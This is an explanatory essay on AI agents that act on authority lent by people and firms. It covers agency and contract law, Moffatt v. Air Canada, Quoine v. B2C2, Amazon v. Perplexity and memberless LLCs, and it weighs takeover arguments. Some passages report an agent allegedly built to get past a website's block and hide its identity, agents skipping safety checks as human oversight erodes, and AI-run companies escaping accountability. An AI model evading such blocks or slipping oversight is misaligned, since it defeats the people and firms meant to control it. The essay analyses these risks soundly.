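# Acting on borrowed authority: AI agents that work in the name of people and companies

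## The argument that AI lacks standing, and the reply that standing can be lent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or websites. It can book a flight, for example, while a chatbot only answers questions about flights. The agent acts in the name of a person or company, called its principal. When it books a flight, the airline issues the ticket to the traveller, and when it orders supplies for a firm, the supplier sends the invoice to the firm. In law, an agent is a person who represents another person. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn against applying the legal meaning to AI agents, because they are fundamentally software.

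This way of working bears on an older dispute about how much power a very capable AI could gain. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion, describes it as a process in which artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, do so at an accelerating rate, and soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. Some sceptics object that even such a system would get little done, because banks, courts, firms and officials deal only with parties they recognise, a limit called the institutional constraint. The reply is that an AI doesn't need recognition of its own, because the people and companies that deploy it lend it theirs.

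### A purchasing agent and what it borrows

Take a kitchenware shop with six employees. The owner connects an AI agent to the stock records, the shop's email, a supplier's ordering site and the bank. One Monday the agent orders 200 kettles, pays the supplier's £3,000 invoice and rejects a customer's refund request for a toaster.

| What the agent does | What the act requires | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
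| Orders 200 kettles | A customer account, and a buyer whom the supplier can hold to the contract | The firm opened the account and owes the price |
| Pays £3,000 | A bank account, and an authorisation that the bank accepts as the account holder's | The firm holds the account, and its owner authorises the payment |
| Rejects the refund claim | The right to decide for the firm, and someone the customer can take the matter up with | The owner hands over the decision, and the firm answers for it |

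The agent does the work of noticing that kettles are running low, comparing prices and reading the customer's complaint. Everything in the right-hand column comes from the firm. The software lacks standing, which is the position of a party that others accept as able to hold accounts, sign contracts, make decisions with legal effect and answer for them. The firm has standing and lends it to the agent when the agent acts in the firm's name.

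Lending standing to software requires attribution, a rule by which an act that a program carries out counts as the act of a particular person or company. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a set of teaching materials, explains that the law sometimes does this between people, treating one person's actions as though another person had done them. Without attribution, the supplier that received an order for 200 kettles from a program would have nobody to bill.

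### The sceptical argument

In premises, the argument runs:

1. Most large results in the world depend on other people and institutions, who must recognise an actor and cooperate with it.
2. Institutions recognise persons and companies, and an AI system is neither.
3. An actor that institutions do not recognise cannot get what recognition brings.
4. Therefore intelligence alone does not give an AI the power to act in the world on a large scale.

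Sceptics rarely state the third premise. It looks too obvious to need stating, and the reply goes after it.

A well-known source for the first premise is *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), an essay by François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library. He argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence and of how self-improving systems behave. In his view, intelligence is situational. A brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other humans and a culture, and exceptional intelligence does not bring proportionally exceptional power over one's circumstances. His evidence was that people with extremely high IQs don't in practice have exceptional control over their surroundings, as they would if raw brainpower were enough. He also expected that when one part of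 a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks.

Much of Chollet's essay is about how minds develop, with examples such as feral children and a human brain in an octopus's body, and it doesn't offer a theory of institutions such as banks. The institutional argument applies his general claim to one feature of the situation, whether anybody will deal with you. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an article in the magazine *The New Atlantis*, argues along similar lines against takeover stories in which pure intelligence dominates without constraint.

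The best-known answer to Chollet came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) grants that no mind works independently of its environment, but argues that little follows from this. A system may need some experience of its situation without needing a lot of it or taking decades to acquire it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed what human players had worked out over centuries. Differences among humans are also poor evidence about minds far outside the human range, because all humans have much the same brain. Similarly, the failure of even the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets would not show that humans could not reach the Moon.

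These are good objections to Chollet's inference from human geniuses, but they are weaker against premise 1. Of MIRI's examples, a Go program needs no counterparty, but an AI that outplays the stock market needs a broker to accept its orders. MIRI comes closest to denying the premise outright with a hypothetical system that can design proteins to order, build its own biological machinery and stop depending on most of the human economy. Such a system would escape the institutional constraint, though it would presumably need someone's laboratory to get started.

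The philosopher John Searle's work shows most clearly why cleverness cannot simply replace recognition. A pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a twenty-euro note buys lunch only because people accept it as money. *Human Social Reality and Language* calls the second kind of function a status function, which an object or person can perform only as long as people collectively accept that it has a certain status. The general form is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a click on a button counts as the shop's order in the supplier's system, and a string of characters counts as a payment instruction at the bank.

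For Searle, statuses can build on one another, as when certain noises count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise and the promise as a contract. They also connect to other statuses. His money sits in a bank account, his employer pays into it, and he uses it to pay taxes and credit card bills, all of which are status functions too. Together, these statuses create what Searle calls deontic powers: rights, duties, permissions and authorisations. These give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. The supplier ships the kettles because it has a duty to ship them. An AI purchasing agent may write a flawless payment instruction, but the bank will not move any money unless it accepts the instruction as the account holder's.

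Philosophers dispute Searle's theory. *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* argues that he overestimates the role of language in institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* compares collective-acceptance theories like his with the coordination theories of David Lewis and Francesco Guala, in which each party keeps to a practice because it expects the others to. The sceptic can accept either kind of theory, since a bank account that nobody honours is useless under both. But premise 2 looks less stable if recognition rests on mutual expectation, because a few large banks that began to accept software as an account holder could lead the rest to do the same.

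Premise 2 is a claim about present law. Searle himself points out that a corporation is a new entity that exists because the law declares it to, not a relabelled building or group of people, so recognition does not require a human body. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott follows American common law as it stood when she wrote, in about 2006. Corporations can be principals or agents because they can hold rights and owe obligations, while a computer program can be neither and is legally an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

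Legislators could move that line by giving artificial systems legal personality of their own, which would make premise 2 false. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) examines the case for doing so. An article in *Communications of the ACM* proposes a smaller change, in which courts would treat sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents of the people who use them, mainly to protect those people and the third parties they deal with.

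A system does not earn recognition simply by being better at the job. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that someone who knows more has the right to rule. Estlund's subject is political authority, but the point also applies to purchases. An agent that chooses kettles better than the owner does not gain the right to spend her money by doing so.

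### The reply, and the premise it attacks

The reply accepts the first two premises. In the same form:

1. To get a result that depends on recognition, an AI agent needs only that others treat its act as the act of a party they recognise.
2. Persons and companies can bring this about by lending the agent their standing.
3. They have reasons to do so, since the agent saves labour and their competitors may be using one.
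4. Therefore an AI can get results that depend on recognition while having none of its own.

If this is right, premise 3 of the sceptical argument is false. The supplier recognises the shop as the other party to the contract, so it ships 200 kettles without any view on whether software can be a party.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects far more capable AI agents to do something close to this on a larger scale, using contracts and courts to cooperate and compete, and so becoming "consumers of law". The purchasing agent already uses the law in a small way, on the firm's behalf.

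The sceptic is still literally right that intelligence alone gives no power to act, but an intelligent agent can act when a principal is willing to lend it authority. The dispute is therefore about how willing principals are to do so, and what they keep back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegation from merely splitting up a task because delegation also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. On DeMott's account of the law, those three cannot all pass to the delegate when it is a program. A shop can in practice give an agent the authority to order kettles, but the shop still owes the money for them.

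### Three ways to lend standing

A payment mandate is a signed digital record of what an agent may pay for, and within what limits. The shop's owner might sign one that covers kitchen goods from two named suppliers, up to £3,000 a month. The actions she has authorised are the agent's scope. This scope is sent with the request, so a seller or bank can check the order against the limit before going ahead.

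Owners can also let the agent use an account or credential, such as a login to the ordering site, a card number or a company email address. The supplier then sees only that the shop's account has placed an order. It may have no way to tell whether a person or a program placed it, or to learn that the owner told the agent never to spend more than £500 at a time. Unless the account enforces that limit, it exists only in the agent's instructions. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues want narrower permissions that specify which operations an agent may perform on which data. They also describe the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks an agent with valid credentials into misusing them.

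A principal can lend an agent the right to decide in its name without giving it a token. When the agent rejects the toaster claim, no money moves and no third party checks a signature. The firm has arranged for the agent's answer to count as its own. This form of lending is the hardest to see from outside, because the customer gets the same letter whether or not an employee considered the claim.

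Holding a credential does not automatically give someone the right to decide. DeMott recounts an American case in which a man with an email address at the company Recovery Express agreed to buy disused railcars for scrap. He took the railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. Recovery Express had let him use the address, so the seller sued the company, but lost. The court held that an email domain does not by itself give its user authority to commit the company, reasoning that otherwise the night watchman could sign for the president. A supplier would be in a similar position if it dealt with an AI purchasing agent that had only the shop's email address.

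### The erosion claim

A stronger version of the reply adds a prediction about competition, called the erosion claim. It predicts that firms that delegate more to AI agents and spend less time checking them will work faster and more cheaply, that rivals will do the same or lose business, and that the institutional constraint will eventually be binding formally but not in practice. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that competition works this way. The claim predicts both more delegation and less checking, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

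If delegation grows, agents will be allowed to do more. Evidence of growth would include the shop's monthly limit rising from £3,000 to £30,000, firms letting agents place orders instead of only drafting them, or agents taking on acts that nobody can undo. Evidence against it would include limits that stay the same, firms that try agents and then take the work back, and firms that confine agents to jobs where a mistake does little harm.

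Checking is harder to measure, because the number of checks can rise while the share of actions checked falls. Suppose the owner reads all 20 orders that her agent proposes in a week. A year later the agent places 400 orders a week and she reads 40, so 360 go out unread. Some checks may also be nominal, meaning that a person approves an order without examining it, and the firm's records don't distinguish these from careful ones. How often reviewers catch errors is therefore better evidence than how many orders they approve. If errors deliberately placed in a batch of orders pass more often than they used to, or approvals take seconds where they once took minutes, that supports the second part of the claim. A steady rate of catching errors as volume grows would count against it.

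Some decline in checking is harmless. Tomašev and colleagues note that a delegator who trusts an agent more can monitor it less. If the agent has earned that trust with a good record, it is sensible for the owner to read fewer orders. The erosion claim holds only if checks fall further than the record justifies and competition is the cause. If public offices with no rivals let their checks lapse just as quickly as shops do, boredom or convenience would explain the decline better than competition.

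There are credible reasons to expect problems with human oversight of agents. Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Tomašev and colleagues worry about people who keep "nominal authority" over decisions they no longer engage with, and suggest that agents competing on price and latency may have an incentive to skip expensive safety checks. Jones (2026), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, compared the change to a driving licence whose meaning blurs once the car no longer depends on the driver's skill. On this view, people lose power through the "gradual attrition of human engagement". These are arguments about what could happen, and they don't measure how often real shop owners read the orders.

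### How the reply can succeed while the constraint survives

Even if the reply is correct and AI agents can do almost anything in a principal's name, institutions may still constrain them, because the principal lending the standing is part of those institutions and can limit what it lends in several ways.

The person who lends authority to an agent can withhold some of it. The shop's owner may let the agent order stock but keep payments for herself. Tomašev and colleagues recommend matching such limits to the stakes. An agent would have standing permission for routine, reversible work, but its permission for high-stakes work would last only as long as the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. Those the agent deals with can also refuse its requests. An agent reaches a supplier through the supplier's own systems, often through an API, an interface that accepts certain requests from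 outside software and rejects the rest. Desai and Riedl regard these interfaces as one of the main practical restraints on AI agents, arguably stronger in some respects than the legal restraints on a human representative.

Someone who carelessly lends authority to an AI agent can end up in court. According to DeMott, a user whose program malfunctions in a way they never anticipated is in the same position as one whose fax machine malfunctions. The user cannot argue, as an employer sometimes can, that the employee was acting for their own purposes. Desai and Riedl give the example of sales software that sells a product for half its value, and they mention a real company whose AI tools got prices wrong. Its owner honoured the prices quoted to customers and kept testing the software to prevent further errors. Such losses give owners a reason, apart from regulation, to check their software.

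Finally, the lender can withdraw the authority. The owner can cancel the mandate, change the password or take back refund decisions, and the agent, however capable, then has no account to order from. This power is less useful if the firm can no longer do the work itself. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who stop doing routine work lose the ability to do it, or even to judge whether someone else has done it well. A shop whose staff have forgotten how to buy stock can still cut off its purchasing agent, but it will then have trouble filling its shelves.

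## Legal texts and rulings on whose act it is when software acts

Suppose the shop's agent orders 200 kettles at two in the morning, and the owner refuses to pay because she never saw the order. The supplier has to get from a message that a program produced to a debt that the shop owes. It can do so in four steps:

1. The supplier shows where the message came from, for example by pointing to the login that placed the order.
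2. A rule of attribution makes the message the shop's act.
3. A rule on validity stops the owner from escaping merely because no person read the order.
4. If something went wrong, the law of mistake or a special rule on errors decides whether the contract stands.

Legislators dealt with most of this a generation ago, when the programs in question were simple reordering systems.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

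The main American text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 9, an electronic order is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. A supplier can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a password or other security procedure worked. The official comment gives the example of a computer that its owner has programmed to reorder stock. When the computer sends a purchase order in the owner's name, the order is the owner's.

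Section 14 covers the third step. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the version enacted in that state, allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. A program and a person can also form one, for instance when the person clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the sale. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

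UETA's drafters called such a program an "electronic agent", but they regarded it as a tool and held that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left the courts to adapt the definition if such programs arrived.

None of these provisions requires anyone to check what the software does. Contracts are equally valid whether or not the owner reads the orders, so a firm that stops checking loses no legal power. This was true long before current AI agents, and it is not evidence that firms now check less. But if competition pushes them to check less, contract law will not hinder them.

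The careless owner bears the cost of her agent's errors, and UETA gives her little help. Section 10 lets an individual cancel a mistake made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. A customer who types 20 toasters instead of 2 on the shop's website could use this rule, but an owner whose agent orders 2,000 kettles instead of 200 could not, because her own program made the error. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

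### When the program does something unexpected

With a reordering system, someone has at least set the threshold and the quantity, but an agent built on a language model may place an order that nobody foresaw, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, writes in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting that it can be hard to explain what an AI system did and to trace its output to the will of a particular party. These difficulties have led people to question whether contracts made by these systems are valid.

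The commission adopted the Model Law in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. It has no force in a country until legislators there enact it. The text expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input.

Article 7 of the text that UNCITRAL adopted covers whose act it is when an automated system acts. The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding this, as when a supplier's terms make the account holder responsible for every order from the account. If they haven't, the act is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Under the article's third paragraph, nobody can deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. If a shop's agent orders 20,000 kettles, the order is therefore the shop's, even if the shop didn't expect it.

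Article 8 separately addresses whether the supplier can hold the shop to that order. States may leave this article out, and the parties can agree otherwise. Where it applies, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the shop did not expect it. A supplier that has sold this shop 200 kettles a month for years would struggle to argue that an order for 20,000 looked normal. If the agent orders 260, the shop has to pay, because nothing about the order would alert the supplier.

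The first condition may become harder to meet as AI agents become familiar. An owner who knows that agents sometimes misplace a decimal point can hardly claim that she couldn't have expected hers to. On that reading, article 8 would protect early users of a new technology better than later ones, though courts could also ask whether the owner should have expected this particular error.

The Model Law covers contracts and does not change other legal duties. Under article 10, a party normally cannot excuse breaking another legal rule, such as a law on automated decisions about people, by saying it used an automated system.

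### Why a program needs no authority in the legal sense

When a person orders the kettles for the shop, the legal questions are different. The standard American statement of them is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. An agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown her, that the principal wants her to do the act. She has apparent authority when the other side reasonably believes that she may act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did.

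An agent can have apparent authority without actual authority. Suppose a shop owner tells an employee never to spend more than £500, and the employee orders £3,000 worth of kettles. The employee had no actual authority to place that order. But if the owner had introduced him to the supplier as the shop's buyer, he probably had apparent authority, and the shop owes the money.

Neither idea fits a program well. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes. An agent must also consent to act, and owes the principal a duty of loyalty. DeMott led the drafting of the Restatement, whose comment to section 1.04 takes the same view as her article and calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

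Software cannot hold authority in the sense used in agency law, but in practice this makes it easier to lend authority to it. If a shop's program is an instrument, its order to a supplier is the shop's own order, and the supplier need not ask whether the program had authority to place it. The supplier only has to show that the shop was the one using the program, which an email address alone may not do.

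The rule is harsher on the owner than the one for employees. If an employee had exceeded her secret £500 limit, she would have had at least an argument against the supplier. Her argument is weaker if she typed the limit into her agent's settings, because on the instrument view an order above the limit resembles a misprint on her own stationery. She is better off putting the limit where the supplier or the bank will see it.

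### A chatbot's promise and a trading program's knowledge

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

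In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no duty to check one page against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

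The Air Canada case is small and binds no other court. The tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. That finding concerns the airline's own conduct, and the tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract on the airline's behalf. Still, a company that wanted the benefit of an AI agent's work without the responsibility would need the defence that Air Canada tried, and the tribunal rejected it.

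Some legal questions depend on what a party knew, which is harder to determine when a program acts for that party. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a trading program's owner had known when a trade was made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it by algorithm. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems cut off price data, and most of the orders disappeared from the market. The exchange's software then began to close out the positions of customers who had traded on credit, buying the cryptocurrency ether for them at whatever price was on offer.

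B2C2's program was offering ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. Its programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. Quoine noticed the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. Under the common law, a party cannot hold another to a contract if it knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. But no person at B2C2 knew about these trades when they happened.

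The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, because B2C2's program was deterministic and did only what he had written it to do. They considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program up to the time of the trades. He had not set the fallback price believing that someone would one day accept it by mistake, so the trades stood. The majority also thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. Jonathan Mance, an English judge on the panel, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of such trades, and thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

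Article 8 of the Model Law is closer to Mance, since its test is what the other party could reasonably be expected to have known. That test also suits AI agents better, because the majority's method depends on a programmer whose thoughts bear on the trade. When a language model sets a price for the shop's kettles, no programmer chose that price, and the people who trained the model work for another company and know nothing about the shop.

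### Amazon v. Perplexity

Air Canada and B2C2 each ran the software that led to the dispute. But a customer uses a personal shopping agent in another company's online shop, and that company may not want it there.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant. A customer can ask the assistant to find and buy something on Amazon through her account. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI litigation, quotes the appeals court's account of how this works. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating the site. The requests to Amazon come from the customer's own browser.

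Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products had no permission to use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to identify the assistant to Amazon's website with a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity, within 24 hours, released a version designed to evade it. In a cease-and-desist letter that October, Amazon (2025) also complained that the assistant gave customers a worse service, with no option to add a product to an existing delivery. It objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security.

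Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute of 1986, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA makes it an offence to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, she found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation and didn't have it, whether or not the customers had given theirs. The order never took effect, because the appeals court paused it within days.

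If her reasoning had survived, it would have severely limited the authority that customers can lend to an AI assistant. Even if a customer had given the assistant their account, card and exact instructions, its maker would probably still have broken a hacking law, because the shop had not agreed.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court took that to mean a person. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it might be (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The person accessing Amazon's computers therefore had to be either the customer or Perplexity. The court chose the customer, because everything passed through the customer's computer and Perplexity's servers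 never communicated directly with Amazon's.

The court used the same fact to address earlier cases. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit had held a company liable under the CFAA for causing messages to go out on Facebook, even though Facebook's users had given it permission. As Cooley describes the distinction, that company's own systems caused the messages without first going through a user's machine. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), the court found no unlawful access where a browser extension had collected only data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's assistant does more than that extension did, but Perplexity's servers likewise did not access the website directly.

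The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an AI-assisted browser. Under the principle of lenity, a court must resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The court was also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm, which was mostly claims that the assistant might not choose the best product or price. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union against Amazon's reading, welcomed the decision as a win for user control and for independent research on online platforms.

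For the purposes of hacking law, then, the court treated the assistant's visit to Amazon as the customer's own, with the software as an extension of someone Amazon already recognised. But the result depends on where the browser runs, an engineering choice the customer may know nothing about. If it ran in Perplexity's data centre, the court might find that Perplexity had accessed Amazon, even if the customer gave the same instruction, used the same account and received the same parcel. A company can design its product around such a rule, and Ropes & Gray advise AI developers to consider doing so.

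The court deliberately limited its decision. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", it wrote, and it did not address whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for what the assistant does. The answer might also differ for agents with more autonomy, or for companies that control their agents more closely. Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the judges used the evidence so far to assess Amazon's chances at trial.

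Most importantly for lent standing, a footnote in the ruling left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users. The customer's permission makes the visit hers, and she has agreed to Amazon's terms. Eric Goldman, the law professor who published McCarthy's article on his blog, asks there what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, since Amazon could now try to pursue them instead of Perplexity. He sees a bad outcome either way. If websites can forbid access by contract whenever they like, people risk legal trouble for everyday browsing. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and he asks why the law shouldn't support them.

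An earlier dispute suggests that a contract claim can succeed where a claim under hacking law fails. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that the data company hiQ had not broken the CFAA by copying public profiles from LinkedIn. Ropes & Gray recount that the lower court later found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

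### What happened after the August ruling

On 18 August, Amazon petitioned for a new hearing before 11 of the Ninth Circuit's judges. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the panel had ignored an earlier Ninth Circuit decision and failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact. Amazon also disputed that customers decide to visit its store. In the example reported in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, a customer types "order paper towels" without naming a shop, and Perplexity's "reasoning layer" sends the assistant to Amazon, presents the customer's stored credentials and clicks through the pages.

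The court turned Amazon down on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misdescribing to the Ninth Circuit how its own servers behave, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If Amazon can prove that accusation, the August ruling may not help Perplexity much, since it rested on Perplexity's description.

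Perplexity asked the lower court to dismiss the new complaint. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that by 1 December the judge had cut parts of the suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead. Amazon may now try to prove the surviving claims, but the court has not yet found that Perplexity did anything unlawful.

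Without waiting for the courts, Amazon began on 20 September to block Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had launched that month, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon used a pop-up to tell customers who sent Muse to shop there that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse uses stored credentials but can't see them. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision on whether to take part.

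These blocks are good evidence for the sceptic. Muse's users wanted to buy and had lent the agent their accounts and money, but Amazon could still refuse the sale. It is less clear how long shops will want to refuse. Amazon builds its own automated shopping tools, so it has a commercial reason to keep rivals out. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) points out that the block costs Amazon little while people mostly use agents to research products, and that agents might buy from other shops once customers let them make purchases. Amazon's chief executive had said in April that the company was talking to the makers of such agents about an arrangement that worked for everyone.

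### Developers as shadow principals

The legal scholar Christina Lee argues that developers direct an AI agent along with its user, and she calls them "shadow principals". If she is right, the reply to the sceptic is incomplete, because it describes only a principal who lends standing and an agent that uses it, and omits the developers.

In Amazon's example, Perplexity's system selected where to look for the paper towels the customer wanted. A developer can also decide how the agent ranks products, when it asks for confirmation and which requests it refuses, and can change any of this overnight with an update. The customer may never learn of these choices, some of which could favour the developer over her. A person buying on her behalf who steered her towards a shop that paid him a commission would breach his duty of loyalty. Under the Restatement, the program owes her no such duty, so she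 would need a claim against the developer.

This probably doesn't change who made the purchase itself. The towels go to the customer's address, the charge goes to her card, and neither she nor Amazon thinks Perplexity is the buyer. Under article 7, she is the person who used the system to buy them. People also rely on a maker's choices whenever they use a complicated tool. A driver who follows a satnav is still the one driving, even though the manufacturer's software picked the road.

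The satnav comparison gets weaker as the instruction gets vaguer. An assistant told to "buy this brand of paper towels from Amazon" has little to decide, but one told to "keep the house stocked" decides nearly everything, including whether to buy at all, so it sounds odd to say that the customer chose each visit to each shop. Goldman reads the August ruling as inviting courts to examine what a provider does to help its users. On his reading, the provider becomes the one who acts in law once its help passes some line, which is still undefined. He expects inconsistent decisions and expensive defences as courts try to locate that line.

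A court could reasonably hold the customer responsible for the price of the towels and the developer responsible for harm that its design causes. That would strengthen the institutional constraint, because a second party with money and a reputation would have reason to restrain the agent, though how much liability changes what firms do is a separate question. Shops would also gain some leverage. If the developer counts as an actor in its own right, the customer's permission may no longer be enough, and the shop can require its own permission too. Chesney held roughly this in March.

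### A company with no members

In all these cases a person or an ordinary company stands behind the software. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American company law allows for a company with no people in it, whose legal personality a program could use. He has made the argument since 2014, and it relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose owners are called members and can arrange its affairs largely as they like. In outline:

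1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She resigns, and the agreement provides that the company carries on without members.

The company can still own property, make contracts and sue, and the program now determines what it does. The program is still not a legal person, but for most commercial purposes it could act through the company, which is one, and no principal would be left to withdraw its authority. If this works, the sceptic's second premise, that institutions recognise persons and companies and an AI system is neither, would no longer matter, even though it would still be true.

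The third step is the doubtful one. Under the uniform LLC statute that many states follow, a company dissolves once it has gone 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replies that an operating agreement can override this rule, because the statute doesn't list it among the rules that members cannot change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the legal status of autonomous systems, objects that this reading creates a loophole in statutes whose drafters assumed that companies have members, and that a court would be unlikely to accept it. Bayern reads the text carefully, but judges also consider a statute's purpose, and this statute exists to let people do business together.

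Bayern's fallback is to have two LLCs own each other, which gives each a member without involving a human. A court that objected to the first arrangement would probably object to this one too.

Even a valid company of this kind would soon need a bank account and a tax number. American rules against money laundering generally require a bank to identify an individual who controls a company before opening an account for it, and the tax authority asks for a responsible individual when it issues a company's tax number. The founder could supply her own name before she resigned, but her resignation would make the records out of date, and the bank could close the account when it found out. A supplier might also hesitate to give credit to a company with no owner to call, though it could ask for payment in advance.

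The law professor Lynn LoPucki finds the idea alarming. He argues that entities controlled by algorithms are already possible, and that criminals would find them useful because nobody inside such an entity can go to prison. He also doubts that governments would eliminate them, since states and countries compete for the fees that companies pay to register. In this version of the erosion claim, the competitors are the governments that grant legal standing.

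Bayern's second step works without the third. A person can remain the LLC's only member, commit the company to follow a program's decisions, and never look at them. Such a company satisfies the 90-day rule and can give the bank a real person's name. The member can still amend the operating agreement or dissolve the company, so the program's decisions bind the company only as long as she allows it.

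## Rules and rulings on automated decisions in a company's or an official's name

The owner of the kitchenware shop can let software decide refund claims because the decisions are hers to make. An official who cancels a pension uses a power that a statute gave to the holder of the office, and it isn't obvious that a program may use that power. Some legislatures have settled this question in a sentence or two. Others have given people a right to a human decision, which makes some authority harder to delegate to software.

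### Statutes that treat a program's output as an official's decision

Section 6A of Australia's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* lets the Secretary, the public servant who heads the department, arrange to use computer programs, under the Secretary's control, for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. Under the same section, a decision by such a program "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

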